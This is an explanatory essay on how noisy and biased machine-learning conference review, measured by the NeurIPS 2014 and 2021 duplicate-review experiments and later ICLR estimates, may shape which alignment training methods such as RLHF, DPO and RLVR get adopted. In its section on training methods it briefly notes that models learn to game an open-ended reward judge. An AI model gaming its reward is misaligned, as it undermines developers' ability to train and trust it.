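# How noisy conference review affects which alignment training methods get adopted

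## How a conference decides, and what it means to adopt an alignment method

Unlike researchers in many other fields, who use journals, machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The best known are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each meets once a year, and unpaid volunteers from the field decide which papers get in. In 2025 NeurIPS received 21,575 papers for its main track and accepted 5,290, about a quarter, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

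Some of these papers propose alignment training methods, which developers apply to a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text so that it behaves as they or its users intend. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, but only a handful are widely used. Reviewers disagree often enough that one group can accept a paper that another would reject, so luck in review may have affected which methods developers use.

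### One paper's way through review

Suppose a small team develops a new way to train a model on people's preferences and submits the paper to ICML 2026, where the deadline was 28 January. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. In practice the authors' anonymity is weak, because most teams also post a preprint, a public copy released without waiting for peer review, usually on the arXiv server. ICLR accepts submissions that have a nearly identical version there. NeurIPS (2026) only tells reviewers, in its main track handbook, not to look for one. The team can therefore publish its method on the day it submits, and anyone can start using it while the paper is still under review.

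Reviewers bid on the submissions they would like to read, and the organisers use software that draws on those bids to match reviewers to papers. An area chair, a senior researcher who weighs a paper's reviews and recommends a decision, then checks the match. ICML wants four qualified reviewers on each paper and at least three good reviews by the end, and it asks area chairs to replace no more than two of the reviewers. If a reviewer misses the deadline, the area chair recruits an emergency reviewer. Who judges a paper therefore depends on who bid, how the software used the bids, and who was late.

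ICML gave reviewers a month to grade each paper's soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and to give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). A 3 was the highest rejecting score and a 4 the lowest accepting one, and reviewers were supposed to use both sparingly. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, where a 2 meant that the reviewer had quite likely missed the central parts of the paper.

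Authors could respond to their reviews from 24 March. The exchange has three turns (authors, reviewer, authors), each of at most 5,000 characters, and then every reviewer writes a final justification. The reviewers and area chair next discuss the paper out of the authors' sight. The area chair writes a meta-review with a recommendation based on the content of the reviews, not just their average score, and may have to defend it to a senior area chair. Authors learned the outcome on 30 April.

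Area chairs sometimes overrule reviewers. The NeurIPS chairs often sided with area chairs who fought for a paper that reviewers had disliked, and they rejected some highly rated papers after an area chair found problems the reviewers had missed. They also noticed that some reviewers raised a score just to end the back-and-forth with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion, so a final score doesn't always reflect what the reviewer thought.

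Authors usually submit a rejected paper to another venue. ICML gives area chairs a sentence for promising papers that encourages authors to revise and resubmit elsewhere. Our team could have submitted to NeurIPS, where new reviewers started work on 29 May and the organisers ask reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews. If ICLR had rejected the paper, those reviews would have been easy to find, because ICLR keeps the reviews of rejected papers public. NeurIPS publishes them only if the authors agree.

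### Noise and bias

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished bias, the average error in judgments, from noise, the variability of those errors (interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*). In conference review, noise is variation in a paper's scores or decision that comes from which reviewers it happened to get. Bias is a systematic lean for or against a kind of paper or author, which would persist if the conference ran the review again.

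Review at NeurIPS 2021 was noisy. The organisers sent each of 882 papers to two independent committees, and about half of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports 24 papers on which each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts. An author who has seen only one committee can find its unanimous verdict very authoritative.

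*Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial of reviewer bias. The researchers had 133 novice reviewers, mostly students at leading American universities, review 19 papers, and told some of them that the paper they were reviewing had been rejected elsewhere and resubmitted. Those reviewers gave scores 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). The trial covered only novices, but they make up a large part of the reviewer pool.

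Kahneman added that noise is a statistical phenomenon that nobody can identify in a single judgment. If a conference rejected an alignment paper that later became famous, the record shows the rejection and perhaps the reviewers' reasons, but it cannot show that another committee would have accepted the paper.

Noise and bias should also affect the choice of methods differently. A bias against simple methods, for example, would hold back a whole class of ideas year after year. Noise doesn't consistently favor one kind of method, so much of its effect should cancel out over hundreds of papers on similar ideas. But a new method typically appears in one paper, and the noise in a single decision can't cancel out. Resubmission helps, since a paper with an even chance at each conference has a 7 in 8 chance of being accepted within three attempts if the attempts are independent. The odds are worse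 if reviewers know about the earlier rejections and mark the paper down for them, as in the trial.

### What the training methods do

After its initial training, called pretraining, a language model continues the text it is given. If that text is the question "How do I descale a kettle?", the model may answer it or write five more questions about kettles. Developers change this behavior through post-training, which typically has three stages.

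In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model many prompts paired with good responses, and the model learns to produce responses of that form. In the next stage, preference learning, people or a model standing in for them compare two answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model toward the kind of answer they prefer. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses that "reinforcement" is literal, because training can strengthen only attempts that the model already makes now and then.

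The second and third stages began as two parts of one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that predicts human preferences, then train the language model to score highly on it. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the early recipe at roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 100,000 prompts for the reward model and another 100,000 for the reinforcement learning.

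Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, trains on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the loop but replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is right. This works for arithmetic but not for a condolence letter. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, uses both methods. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes its three phases as supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR, and Lambert puts the amounts at about a million examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 checkable prompts.

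Recipes have since grown longer and more varied. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon. Rewards that a program can check mostly come early. RLHF comes last because a judge of open-ended quality is the easiest for a model to learn to game, and the team wanted to keep the model's exposure to it short. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference tuning altogether for reasoning and agent work with checkable outcomes. Methods therefore compete for places in a pipeline that keeps changing. A preference method can lose its place because developers have moved on to tasks with checkable answers, even if no one has shown that a rival method is better.

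### What counts as adoption

Adoption here means use of a method in released models, laboratory training recipes, software libraries or later research. Several measures of adoption exist, and they can give different results.

Citations are the easiest sign of adoption to count, but the weakest evidence of it. Researchers cite methods they use, but also methods they outperform, criticise or list for completeness. Conference rules add to the total because NeurIPS, for example, expects authors to cite and discuss even work that appeared at about the same time as their own, and to compare against it in experiments where feasible. Engineers who use a method in a product without publishing anything add no citations.

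Support in a software library is a closer sign of actual use, because it makes a method easy to try. Teams do rely on such libraries. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) names the public library prime-rl as the framework for its reinforcement learning stage, and Chang and colleagues chose their starting model partly because it worked with the open-source tools they already used. But a library may include a method that few people use, and large laboratories have private code that outsiders cannot inspect.

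A released model is stronger evidence of adoption, because a team used computing time on the method and released the result. *Instella* (2025), an open model with 3 billion parameters, was trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, using preference data from another open project, OLMo 2. This is plainly adoption of DPO, but it doesn't show whether the team compared DPO with alternatives or chose it because it suited ready-made data. Available compute also affects the choice. The Trinity team had used most of its cluster time on pretraining and had only enough left for a light post-training phase. Counting models also gives a small research release the same weight as a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

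The best evidence of adoption is a laboratory's own statement of its recipe, including stages, data and settings. Even this needs careful reading, because a label can stay in use after the procedure it described has changed. The last stage of Rufus-Air is called RLHF, although the team commissioned no new human annotation for any part of the recipe. The label "RLVR" specifies the source of the reward but not the training algorithm. Some of the models in *OLMo-Detect* went through RLVR with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm of the early RLHF systems, while other developers use a newer algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for RLVR.

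However, developers rarely publish full recipes. Chang and colleagues complain that, with a few exceptions such as Tülu 3, reports leave out details another team would need. Closed laboratories disclose the least. Lambert notes that developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, and can say only that by 2026 training ChatGPT and Claude involves many iterative rounds. So the models with the most users contribute the least to any count of adoption. A method could be standard inside those companies and look marginal from outside, or the reverse. Outsiders can measure adoption mostly among developers of open models.

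### Five routes from a decision to adoption

Nobody appears to have measured directly how review noise affects the adoption of alignment methods. A conference decision could plausibly affect adoption in five ways, and a preprint weakens some of them more than others.

The most obvious way a conference affects adoption is by filtering, where a rejection removes the method from view. For ICLR 2026, authors withdrew 5,042 of 19,525 valid submissions before any decision, and the conference rejected another 8,408. Some of that work will have been submitted elsewhere, and some will have been abandoned. If a preprint is already public, filtering works only when the authors give up on the idea or readers ignore papers that no conference has accepted. Filtering may be harsher on papers that check other people's methods. NeurIPS requires negative results to be surprising and to change how the field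 approaches an important question. A careful finding that a little-known variant of DPO is no better than DPO would probably struggle to meet that standard.

Acceptance also brings publicity, though some papers get more than others. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that of the 2,334 papers NeurIPS accepted in 2021, 55 got a talk, 260 a "spotlight" and the rest only a poster. Organisers treat a place on the programme as worth having in itself. When NeurIPS (2026) announced a journal track, it invited 88 papers that journals had already accepted, so that they would "get increased visibility and spark discussion". Attention from a poster matters most for a method that few people have heard of, and can add little for one that developers already use.

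Early use of a method may also help its paper get accepted. NeurIPS asks reviewers whether others are likely to use a paper's ideas or build on them, and when the preprint has been out for months, a reviewer may already know the answer. Accepted methods could therefore be more widely used than rejected ones even if acceptance had no effect on adoption.

Credentials affect adoption more slowly, through the careers of the researchers who hold them. Stelmakh and colleagues point out that a researcher's publication record largely determines academic success, and that early success tends to lead to more. Conference rules sometimes also favor researchers with accepted papers. For its 2027 conference, ICLR allows a researcher only one submission on which no author has yet had a paper accepted at a major venue. A lucky acceptance might therefore affect who gets to develop the next method, without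 helping the current one. Such an effect would be very hard to trace.

The delay is easier to work out. Authors may not submit the same paper to two conferences at once, so our team, rejected by ICML on 30 April, would have waited through a second full cycle. Discussion at NeurIPS ran until 10 August, with the meta-reviews still to come, so the second decision would arrive more than six months after the first submission. This doesn't affect people who read preprints, but it may hurt the authors, because competing work can appear in the meantime. NeurIPS exempts authors from having to outperform a paper only if it appeared after 1 March 2026, and it treats preprints like published papers. A rival method posted in February, after the team's first submission, would therefore count as earlier work at the second.

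Finally, authors change their papers to satisfy reviewers. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS had area chairs write a first meta-review, before the authors responded, listing the concerns that kept the paper from acceptance. *Refining the Review Cycle*, published by NeurIPS, gives an important missing baseline as one example. This could improve the evidence developers use to choose a method, since they most need to see a comparison with a strong existing method. It could also push authors toward whatever comparisons a particular set of reviewers happened to ask for. At ICLR, authors can revise the paper itself during the discussion, while at NeurIPS the changes go into the final version, after acceptance. By then, developers who adopted the method from the first preprint have already chosen it without seeing those changes.

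## 2014 to 2021: two experiments measure how much of acceptance is chance

Measuring review noise directly requires two groups of reviewers to assess the same paper independently. NeurIPS did this in 2014 and again in 2021.

### The 2014 experiment

The program chairs for 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes how they divided the reviewers randomly into two committees and split the area chairs by hand, so that both committees had the expertise they needed. Each chosen paper received two separate sets of reviews, and its authors responded to both. The conference took a paper if either committee accepted it, so authors could only gain from taking part. Reviewers didn't know which papers were in the experiment, but area chairs did and may have been a little kinder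 to them.

Four papers dropped out. Of the remaining 166, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, a disagreement rate of 25.9%. This was roughly what people expected. Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median forecast on a public prediction site was around 30%.

Disagreement was surprisingly high among accepted papers. The two committees made 87 acceptances between them, and in 43 of these the other committee rejected the paper. The flip rate, the share of papers accepted by one committee that the other would reject, was 49.4%, so about half of the conference programme would have been different with other reviewers.

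Both rates are based on the same 43 papers. Each disagreement involves exactly one acceptance, so the flip rate equals the disagreement rate divided by twice the acceptance rate. In an early commentary for Communications of the ACM, John Langford put the flip rate at about 60%, using 26% disagreement and the conference's overall acceptance rate of 22%. The formula gives 59% for those inputs, but the committees happened to accept about 26% of the duplicated papers, and with that rate it gives 49%.

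If two committees each accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would disagree on 37.5% of them, and 75% of the papers accepted by one would be rejected by the other. The real committees' flip rate of 49% was about a third lower than that 75%. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few acceptances. Cortes and Lawrence calculate that the true flip rate could plausibly be between 36% and 62%.

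### The 2021 repeat

By 2021 NeurIPS received more than five times as many papers as in 2014, and many researchers complained that review had become noisier as the conference grew. That year's program chairs, Beygelzimer and colleagues, repeated the experiment, duplicating about five times as many papers as the first one had. They gave each duplicated paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split them at random between the two copies. This time neither the reviewers nor the area chairs knew about the duplication.

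| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement rate under random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Flip rate | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Flip rate under random decisions | 75% | 77.3% |
| Chance that a second committee accepts a rejected paper | 17.5% | 14.9% |
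| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.586 |

The 580 papers in the 2021 column include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. The random baselines are calculated from the acceptance rate. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average, so two committees choosing at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of papers.

The 2021 results were very close to those of 2014. Disagreement was 31% below the random baseline in 2014 and 35% below it in 2021, which gives no support to the complaint that growth had made decisions more arbitrary. The chairs also compared scores from before and after the author responses and reviewer discussions, and found that the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely rose, from 0.575 to 0.586.

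One flaw in the experiment is that authors knew they had two chances. Some told the chairs they would write a detailed response only for the copy with the better scores, and for 50 papers the authors commented on just one copy. NeurIPS accepted only two of those 50, so they can account for very few of the 203 disagreements. Still, duplicated papers had a lower acceptance rate than the rest of the conference (22.7% against 25.8%), and a plausible reason is that authors put uneven effort into the two copies.

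### Borderline papers and star papers

Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. Area chairs had marked whether they would object to moving each decision up or down a step. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these marks to recount the disagreements, leaving out papers that one committee rejected and the other weakly accepted, and papers that one narrowly rejected and the other accepted as an ordinary poster. The disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%.

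When the two committees split on a paper, the chairs also showed area chairs and senior area chairs what the other committee had written. Respondents called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement in 48% of the answers, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. The answers covered 99 of the 203 papers, and the people who replied may have been more diligent than those who didn't.

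The 16.0% figure better reflects how often committees held firmly opposed views. But a paper that falls just short is still rejected, so 23.0% is the relevant figure for how noise affects acceptance.

The choice of papers to highlight was close to random. One committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk (an "oral") or a spotlight and the other picked 25, with 3 in common. When one committee highlighted a paper, the other did not 89% of the time, compared with 97% under random selection. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues point out in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, their first report of the results, that each committee rejected more than half of the other's spotlights (13 of 25 in one case and 13 of 23 in the other).

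The six orals did better, as the other committee accepted all of them as posters. But it rejected 26 of the 54 orals and spotlights combined (48%), compared with 51% of ordinary posters, so highlighted papers were hardly safer than posters. Area chairs choose highlights partly for their interest to a broad audience, which may be more a matter of taste than a score is. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a paper on a new training method gets a spotlight because it is better than the posters.

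Greater selectivity would probably raise the flip rate. If NeurIPS had also rejected every poster that area chairs were willing to drop, its acceptance rate would have been 16.0% and its flip rate 63.2%. If it had instead accepted the near misses as well, its acceptance rate would have been 34.4% and its flip rate 42.7%. Part of that difference arises because even random committees have a lower flip rate when they accept more papers. Compared with the random baseline, the stricter conference would have done worse than the real one, and the more generous conference would have done no better.

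### Where the disagreement comes from

Reviewers of the same paper mostly comment on different things. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split the reviews of the 298 duplicated papers from 2021 whose reviews are public into about 24,000 points. Only 34% of the points made in one committee also came up in the other, even counting loose matches. A paper's reviewers, typically seven or eight across both committees, raised 27 distinct issues, and 81% of issues were each raised by only one reviewer.

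Reviews also contained errors. In a subset of 101 papers, the paper's text clearly contradicted 18% of the reviews' concrete claims. This check used the final versions, so authors may have fixed some of the problems after review. The public sample also leans toward accepted papers. These limitations are unlikely to explain the low overlap, though. A committee of three or four people notices only some of what could be said about a paper, and a different committee notices other things.

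Cortes and Lawrence approached the same question through the scores. For 2014 they fitted a model to about 6,000 scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, which treats each score as a sum:

score = shared paper quality + reviewer offset + personal opinion

Shared quality is the part of a score that all of a paper's reviewers agree on. The offset is a reviewer's general harshness or generosity, which is the same for every paper that person reviews. Personal opinion is the remainder, one reviewer's view of one paper. In the model, each part follows a bell curve, with estimated variances of 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for offsets and 1.27 for opinion. Offsets therefore typically move a score by about half a point, and personal opinion by a little over one point.

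Chairs can estimate and subtract the offsets, as NeurIPS chairs had done since at least 2005. Quality and opinion then make up nearly equal shares of the score. Two reviewers of the same paper have only its quality in common, so their scores should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50. The often-repeated finding that half of a review score is subjective comes from this calculation.

Cortes and Lawrence call this 0.50 consistent with the correlation of 0.55 they observed between the two committees. But the 0.55 is a correlation between committee averages, and averages should agree better than single scores. Averaging three independent reviewers' scores leaves the variance from quality unchanged and divides the variance from opinion by three. The model therefore predicts 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75, or 0.72 with the offsets left in. The observed correlation has a standard error of 0.065,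 so 0.75 is about three standard errors too high, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

The gap suggests that reviewers on one committee agree for reasons unrelated to the paper's quality. They read each other's reviews, discuss the paper and adjust their scores. A model fitted to data from only one committee per paper treats this agreement as an effect of quality. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) found a similar gap in other data and gives discussion as a likely cause. It cites measurements at ICLR in which disagreement among a paper's reviewers fell by 9 to 10% after the authors responded. At NeurIPS 2021, agreement between committees hardly changed over the same stage.

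By a rough calculation, lowering the prediction from 0.75 to 0.55 would require about a quarter of the 1.28 to be agreement within one committee that the other didn't share. The paper itself would then explain about 37% of the variance in a score instead of 50%.

Cortes and Lawrence used their model to simulate a conference with three reviewers per paper. In the simulation, about 63% of accepted papers were accepted again in a second review, compared with about half in the real experiment. They note that the difference is within the statistical error and that the simulation leaves out the discussion stage. Statistical error could explain this difference alone, but the model also overestimated the correlation, and by more, so it probably makes review look more consistent than it was.

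### What one decision tells an author

Of 1,000 papers like those in the 2021 experiment, the first committee would accept 227, and the second would accept 112 (49%) of those. The second would also accept 115 (15%) of the 773 papers that the first rejected.

Before any review, a paper has a 23% chance of being accepted by the second committee. Acceptance by the first committee raises this to 49%, while rejection lowers it only to 15%. Acceptance is therefore useful evidence about a paper, but rejection is weak evidence because most papers are rejected, including many decent ones. If all we know about an alignment method is that a conference rejected its paper, we should think only slightly less of it.

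The 15% figure counts withdrawn papers as rejections. Authors usually withdraw when the reviews are bad, and excluding those papers raises the chance to 18%. Both figures are averages. A very weak paper has almost no chance with any committee, while one that was narrowly rejected may have close to an even chance with another.

### Three tries at a 25% chance

If authors keep resubmitting a paper that has a 25% chance of acceptance at each conference, and the decisions are independent, it will be rejected three times in a row with probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.42. It therefore gets in within three tries 58% of the time. Out of 100 such papers, 25 get in on the first try and 33 more after one or two rejections, so noise has delayed more than half of the papers that eventually get in.

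The 2021 experiment shows that assuming independence overstates a paper's chance of acceptance over two tries. Two independent committees that each accept 22.7% of papers would accept 40% between them. The real committees accepted 302 of the 882 between them, or 34%. The real figure is lower because the committees partly agreed on which papers were weak, so a paper that has been rejected once is on average less likely to be accepted than a new one. A third try would presumably also add less than independence implies, though nobody has measured it.

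Revision between submissions should help a paper, but it may be hurt if reviewers know it was rejected before or if a competing paper has appeared. Some authors also stop resubmitting. Cortes and Lawrence found that at least a third of the papers rejected in 2014 were published elsewhere, but they could not find almost half of the rejected papers anywhere.

*A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models how authors' decisions to stop resubmitting affect which papers a conference accepts. In each round, an author either submits to a prestigious conference or settles for a certain but less valuable outlet such as arXiv, and acceptance at the conference is worth less the later it comes. Authors who know exactly how good their papers are learn nothing from a rejection, so if it made sense to submit once, they keep submitting until the paper gets in.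 The conference therefore eventually accepts every paper above some quality level, which can be well below the bar it applies in each round. This difference, which Zhang and colleagues call the resubmission gap, is wider when reviews are noisier, authors are more patient or the conference is more prestigious.

Real authors are less sure of their work, so they learn from reviews and sometimes give up. In the same model, papers just above the effective cutoff need the most rounds. Noise would therefore hurt a borderline paper most when its author is impatient, such as a doctoral student about to graduate. A large laboratory that has already put its method into a product can wait, or not submit at all.

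### ICLR from 2017 to 2025

Both experiments took place before 2023, when DPO appeared and prompted many papers on preference training. The NeurIPS 2021 experiment is the most recent direct measurement. For later years, the best evidence is Huang's estimate for ICLR, which uses the conference's public scores and decisions from 2017 to 2025, covering 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews.

Huang first uses a statistical model to separate the quality of each paper from the noise in its scores, allowing for the different rating scales that ICLR used over the years. A second model, fitted to ICLR's actual decisions, estimates a paper's chance of acceptance from the average and spread of its scores. Huang then simulates two new committees for each paper, with as many reviewers as ICLR typically used that year. The two committees disagree between 20% and 25% of the time in every year.

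ICLR's disagreement rate is similar to that of NeurIPS, but ICLR accepted a larger share of the papers on which it reached a decision, about 40% in recent years. Random committees accepting at that rate would disagree 48% of the time, so the ICLR committees are further from chance than those at NeurIPS. The estimated flip rate for 2025 is 34%, well below the 51% measured at NeurIPS 2021, partly because ICLR accepts a larger share of papers.

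The estimate did not pass every check, which limits how far it can be trusted. Huang set the simulation for 2021 to the NeurIPS acceptance rate and compared it with the NeurIPS experiment, where the real committees had disagreed on 26.6% of papers, excluding withdrawn ones.

- With four reviewers per paper, which was probably the usual number at NeurIPS 2021, the simulated committees disagreed on only 21.9%. That is too consistent, and the difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.008).
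- With three reviewers, they disagreed on 24.0%, which is compatible with the experiment (p ≈ 0.15).
- With four reviewers and some added randomness in the final decision, they disagreed on 25.7%, also compatible.

Huang also split the reviewers of real ICLR papers into two halves and applied the decision model to each half. The halves disagreed on 29.6% of papers, close to the 29.4% the simulation predicted. Huang warns that this match is weak evidence because the model had been fitted to the same scores. The two halves had also taken part in the same discussion, so the test can't detect the false agreement that discussion creates.

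When Huang made the simulated reviewers much more reliable than estimated, the results clearly conflicted with the NeurIPS experiment, but they still fit when the reviewers were made much noisier. The data therefore rule out ICLR reviewing being far more consistent than estimated, but not its being noisier. The estimate of noise seems more likely to be too low than too high, though Huang doesn't claim it is a lower bound, since ICLR and NeurIPS may differ in other ways.

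Huang finds no robust trend over the nine years, although submissions grew about 24-fold. Disagreement rose by 0.25 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the number of reviewers held at two, it rose by 0.62 points a year, a statistically significant increase. But authors increasingly withdrew weak papers before a decision, so the remaining papers were harder to decide on. When Huang included the withdrawn papers, the rise shrank to 0.21 points a year and was no longer significant. ICLR also went from about three reviews per paper to about four in 2021, which should have made decisions more consistent.

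Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, interpret the same ICLR scores differently. They estimate that noise in a paper's average score grows by about 4% each time the number of submissions doubles, and argue that the true effect of reviewer workload is larger because the extra reviews per paper hid some of it. The evidence is thin, though they may be right. Most of the rise comes from 2017, the year with the fewest submissions. On their scale, noise was 0.064 in 2018 and 0.066 in 2025, after a twelvefold increase in papers. They also drop 2020 as an outlier caused by the pandemic, whereas Huang notes that ICLR allowed only four widely spaced scores that year, which could by itself make reviewers appear to disagree more. Nine yearly data points are too few to establish whether there is a small trend, but a large increase in noise would probably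 have been visible.

### Consistency is not correctness

Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating agreement between committees as a goal in itself. Two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly, but their decisions would be worthless. Langford gives a similar example of a conference that accepts every paper whose file has a checksum (a number calculated from its contents) ending in two binary zeros. It would accept about a quarter of papers, and its flip rate would be zero.

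If each paper has a right decision, one committee must be wrong whenever two disagree, so at least 11.5% of the decisions in the 2021 experiment were errors. The experiment can't measure how often both committees were wrong about the same paper. Cortes and Lawrence used later citations as an outside measure of correctness and found that, among accepted papers, citations had no correlation with reviewers' quality scores.

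They also argue that inconsistent reviewer errors may be better than consistent ones. If every reviewer undervalues simple methods, resubmitting a good paper about one won't help. If only some do, and the paper has a 25% chance of acceptance each time, it has better than even odds of getting in within three tries.

This is a good argument, but random errors also do harm. They help bad papers get in. A paper with a 15% chance at each conference has a 39% chance of acceptance within three tries, again assuming independence. The delay also hurts authors who did nothing wrong, and Cortes and Lawrence worry about universities and companies that judge young researchers by a few conference decisions. The argument is strongest where authors can wait and resubmit, and readers can find the preprint in the meantime.

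Liu and colleagues express the error of a committee's average score, measured as a squared distance from the right value, as its variance plus the square of its bias. Giving all reviewers the same checklist lowers the variance because they look for the same things, but it may also add bias if they neglect what the list leaves out. The checklist helps only when the drop in variance is larger than the squared bias it adds. In simulations with language models as reviewers, a checklist built from past reviews cut the error of a three-reviewer committee by 58% on NeurIPS papers and 21% on ICLR papers. Using language models as actual reviewers carries a greater risk of bias, since their scoring errors are two to four times as correlated as those of humans, according to *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026).

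The "right value" in this formula is the average score that all eligible reviewers would give without a checklist. Liu and colleagues chose it because nobody can observe a paper's true quality. Their measure therefore captures luck in the choice of reviewers but not prejudices that the whole field shares. If most reviewers undervalue simple methods, a committee that marks them down by the same amount counts as making no error.

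## 2017 to 2026: tests for bias in who and what gets accepted

The duplicate-review experiments compared the decisions of two committees, so they could not detect a bias that both committees shared. The strongest evidence about bias comes from experiments that change what reviewers know about a paper. Most studies instead compare decisions on papers that look similar but may differ in ways nobody recorded.

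### Famous authors and institutions

The best-known experiment took place at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining whose reviewers had always seen authors' names. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes how the organisers randomly split the reviewers into two equal groups, only one of which saw names and affiliations. Every paper got two reviewers from each group.

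Tomkins and colleagues found that reviewers who saw authors' names were more likely to favor papers from famous authors and top institutions. The odds of a positive review (the chance of a positive review divided by the chance of a negative one) were multiplied by 1.63 for a famous author, 1.58 for a top university and 2.10 for a top company. A paper with a 50% chance of a positive review from a reviewer who didn't know the authors would have a 62% chance if the reviewer knew that an author was famous, and a 68% chance if the reviewer knew that it came from a top company. For papers with a female author, the multiplier was 0.78. This was not statistically significant by itself, but it was consistent with earlier experiments, and the combined evidence shows a significant penalty.

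The experiment has some weaknesses. Reviewers who saw names bid on 22% fewer papers and preferred those from top institutions, so by the time they read a paper, the two groups may have differed in more than whether they could see the authors' names. The organisers also ended the experiment before the discussion stage, so it measured reviews, not acceptance decisions. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) add in *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* that the analysis relied on a rough estimate of each paper's quality, a method that later work showed can't reliably limit false alarms.

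*Causal inference with textual data* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 5,027 ICLR submissions in which the most prestigious authors' scores fell significantly after the conference began hiding names. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all hide names now, so this result mainly shows what could happen when reviewers find out who wrote a paper.

Area chairs could also favor prestigious institutions. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) tested this at ICLR 2020 with a model that predicts acceptance from a paper's average score and whether it came from one of the ten top-ranked universities. In the model, coming from one of the ten raised the chance of acceptance as much as an extra 0.15 points in the average score (p = 0.028), enough to take a paper from a 50% chance to about 59%.

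This effect is small compared with the noise. In the model that Cortes and Lawrence fitted to NeurIPS 2014, reviewers' personal opinions typically move a three-reviewer average by about 0.65 points, on a similar scoring scale. The result is also fragile. Most of it came from three universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell), and because each university was tested separately, one or two could look significant by chance. When Tran and colleagues also controlled for the last author's reputation, the p-value for the top ten rose to 0.072. Papers from Microsoft received a penalty equivalent to 0.50 points, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for well-known institutions.

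Chen and colleagues found a tendency in the opposite direction. They took 5,313 borderline ICLR papers from 2017 to 2022, with average ratings between 5 and 7, and ranked institutions by their number of past ICLR acceptances. They then paired each of the 1,585 papers from the top 30% with a paper on a similar topic from a lower-ranked institution. The paired papers had the same or nearly the same ratings and were usually from the same year.

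Area chairs accepted 51.2% of the papers from top institutions and 53.7% of the papers paired with them. They accepted only the top institution's paper in 178 pairs and only the other paper in 218, which gives an odds ratio of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00). The difference came from pairs with average ratings below 6, where area chairs accepted 14.7% of the papers from top institutions and 21.3% of the others. Higher-rated pairs showed no clear difference.

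Both studies use reviewers' ratings as a proxy for quality, so neither can rule out bias in the ratings themselves. If reviewers recognize well-known groups and rate them generously, a paper from a top institution would be a little weaker than its partner with the same ratings, and a fair area chair would reject it more often. Chen and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with reviewers favoring prestigious institutions. Likewise, the boost that Tran and colleagues found could reflect real quality that the ratings missed. The two studies still make a large, consistent bias among area chairs unlikely.

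### What sways individual reviewers

The trial of bias against resubmitted papers, described earlier, had a stronger design because Stelmakh and colleagues chose at random which reviewers to tell that a paper had been rejected before. The participants thought they were only trying out as reviewers for ICML 2020, so they had a reason to take the task seriously. Reviewers who were told of a rejection lowered their scores for quality more than for any other specific criterion.

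About 35% of ICML's own reviewers in 2020 were relatively junior, and every submission had at least one of them. If one reviewer in three lowers their score by the 0.78 points found in the trial, the average score falls by 0.26, more than the boost Tran and colleagues estimated for papers from a top university.

Even so, in each of the four years that Tran and colleagues studied, ICLR accepted papers that had been online for more than three months at a higher rate than newer ones. Many of the older papers had probably been rejected by another conference. The two findings are compatible because authors revise their papers and give up on the weakest, and reviewers often don't know about an earlier rejection.

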